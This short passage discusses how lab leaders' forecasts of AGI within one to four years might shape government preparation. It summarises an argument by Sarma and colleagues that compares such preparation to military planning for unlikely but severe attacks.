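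Lab leaders' predicted dates can still influence plans. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including lab leaders, expect AGI within one to four years, and that governments would have to prepare much faster if those forecasts are right. They compare this to military planning, in which a government prepares for an attack it considers unlikely because the damage would be so great. By that argument, a minister could give the leaders' dates little weight and still prepare for them.
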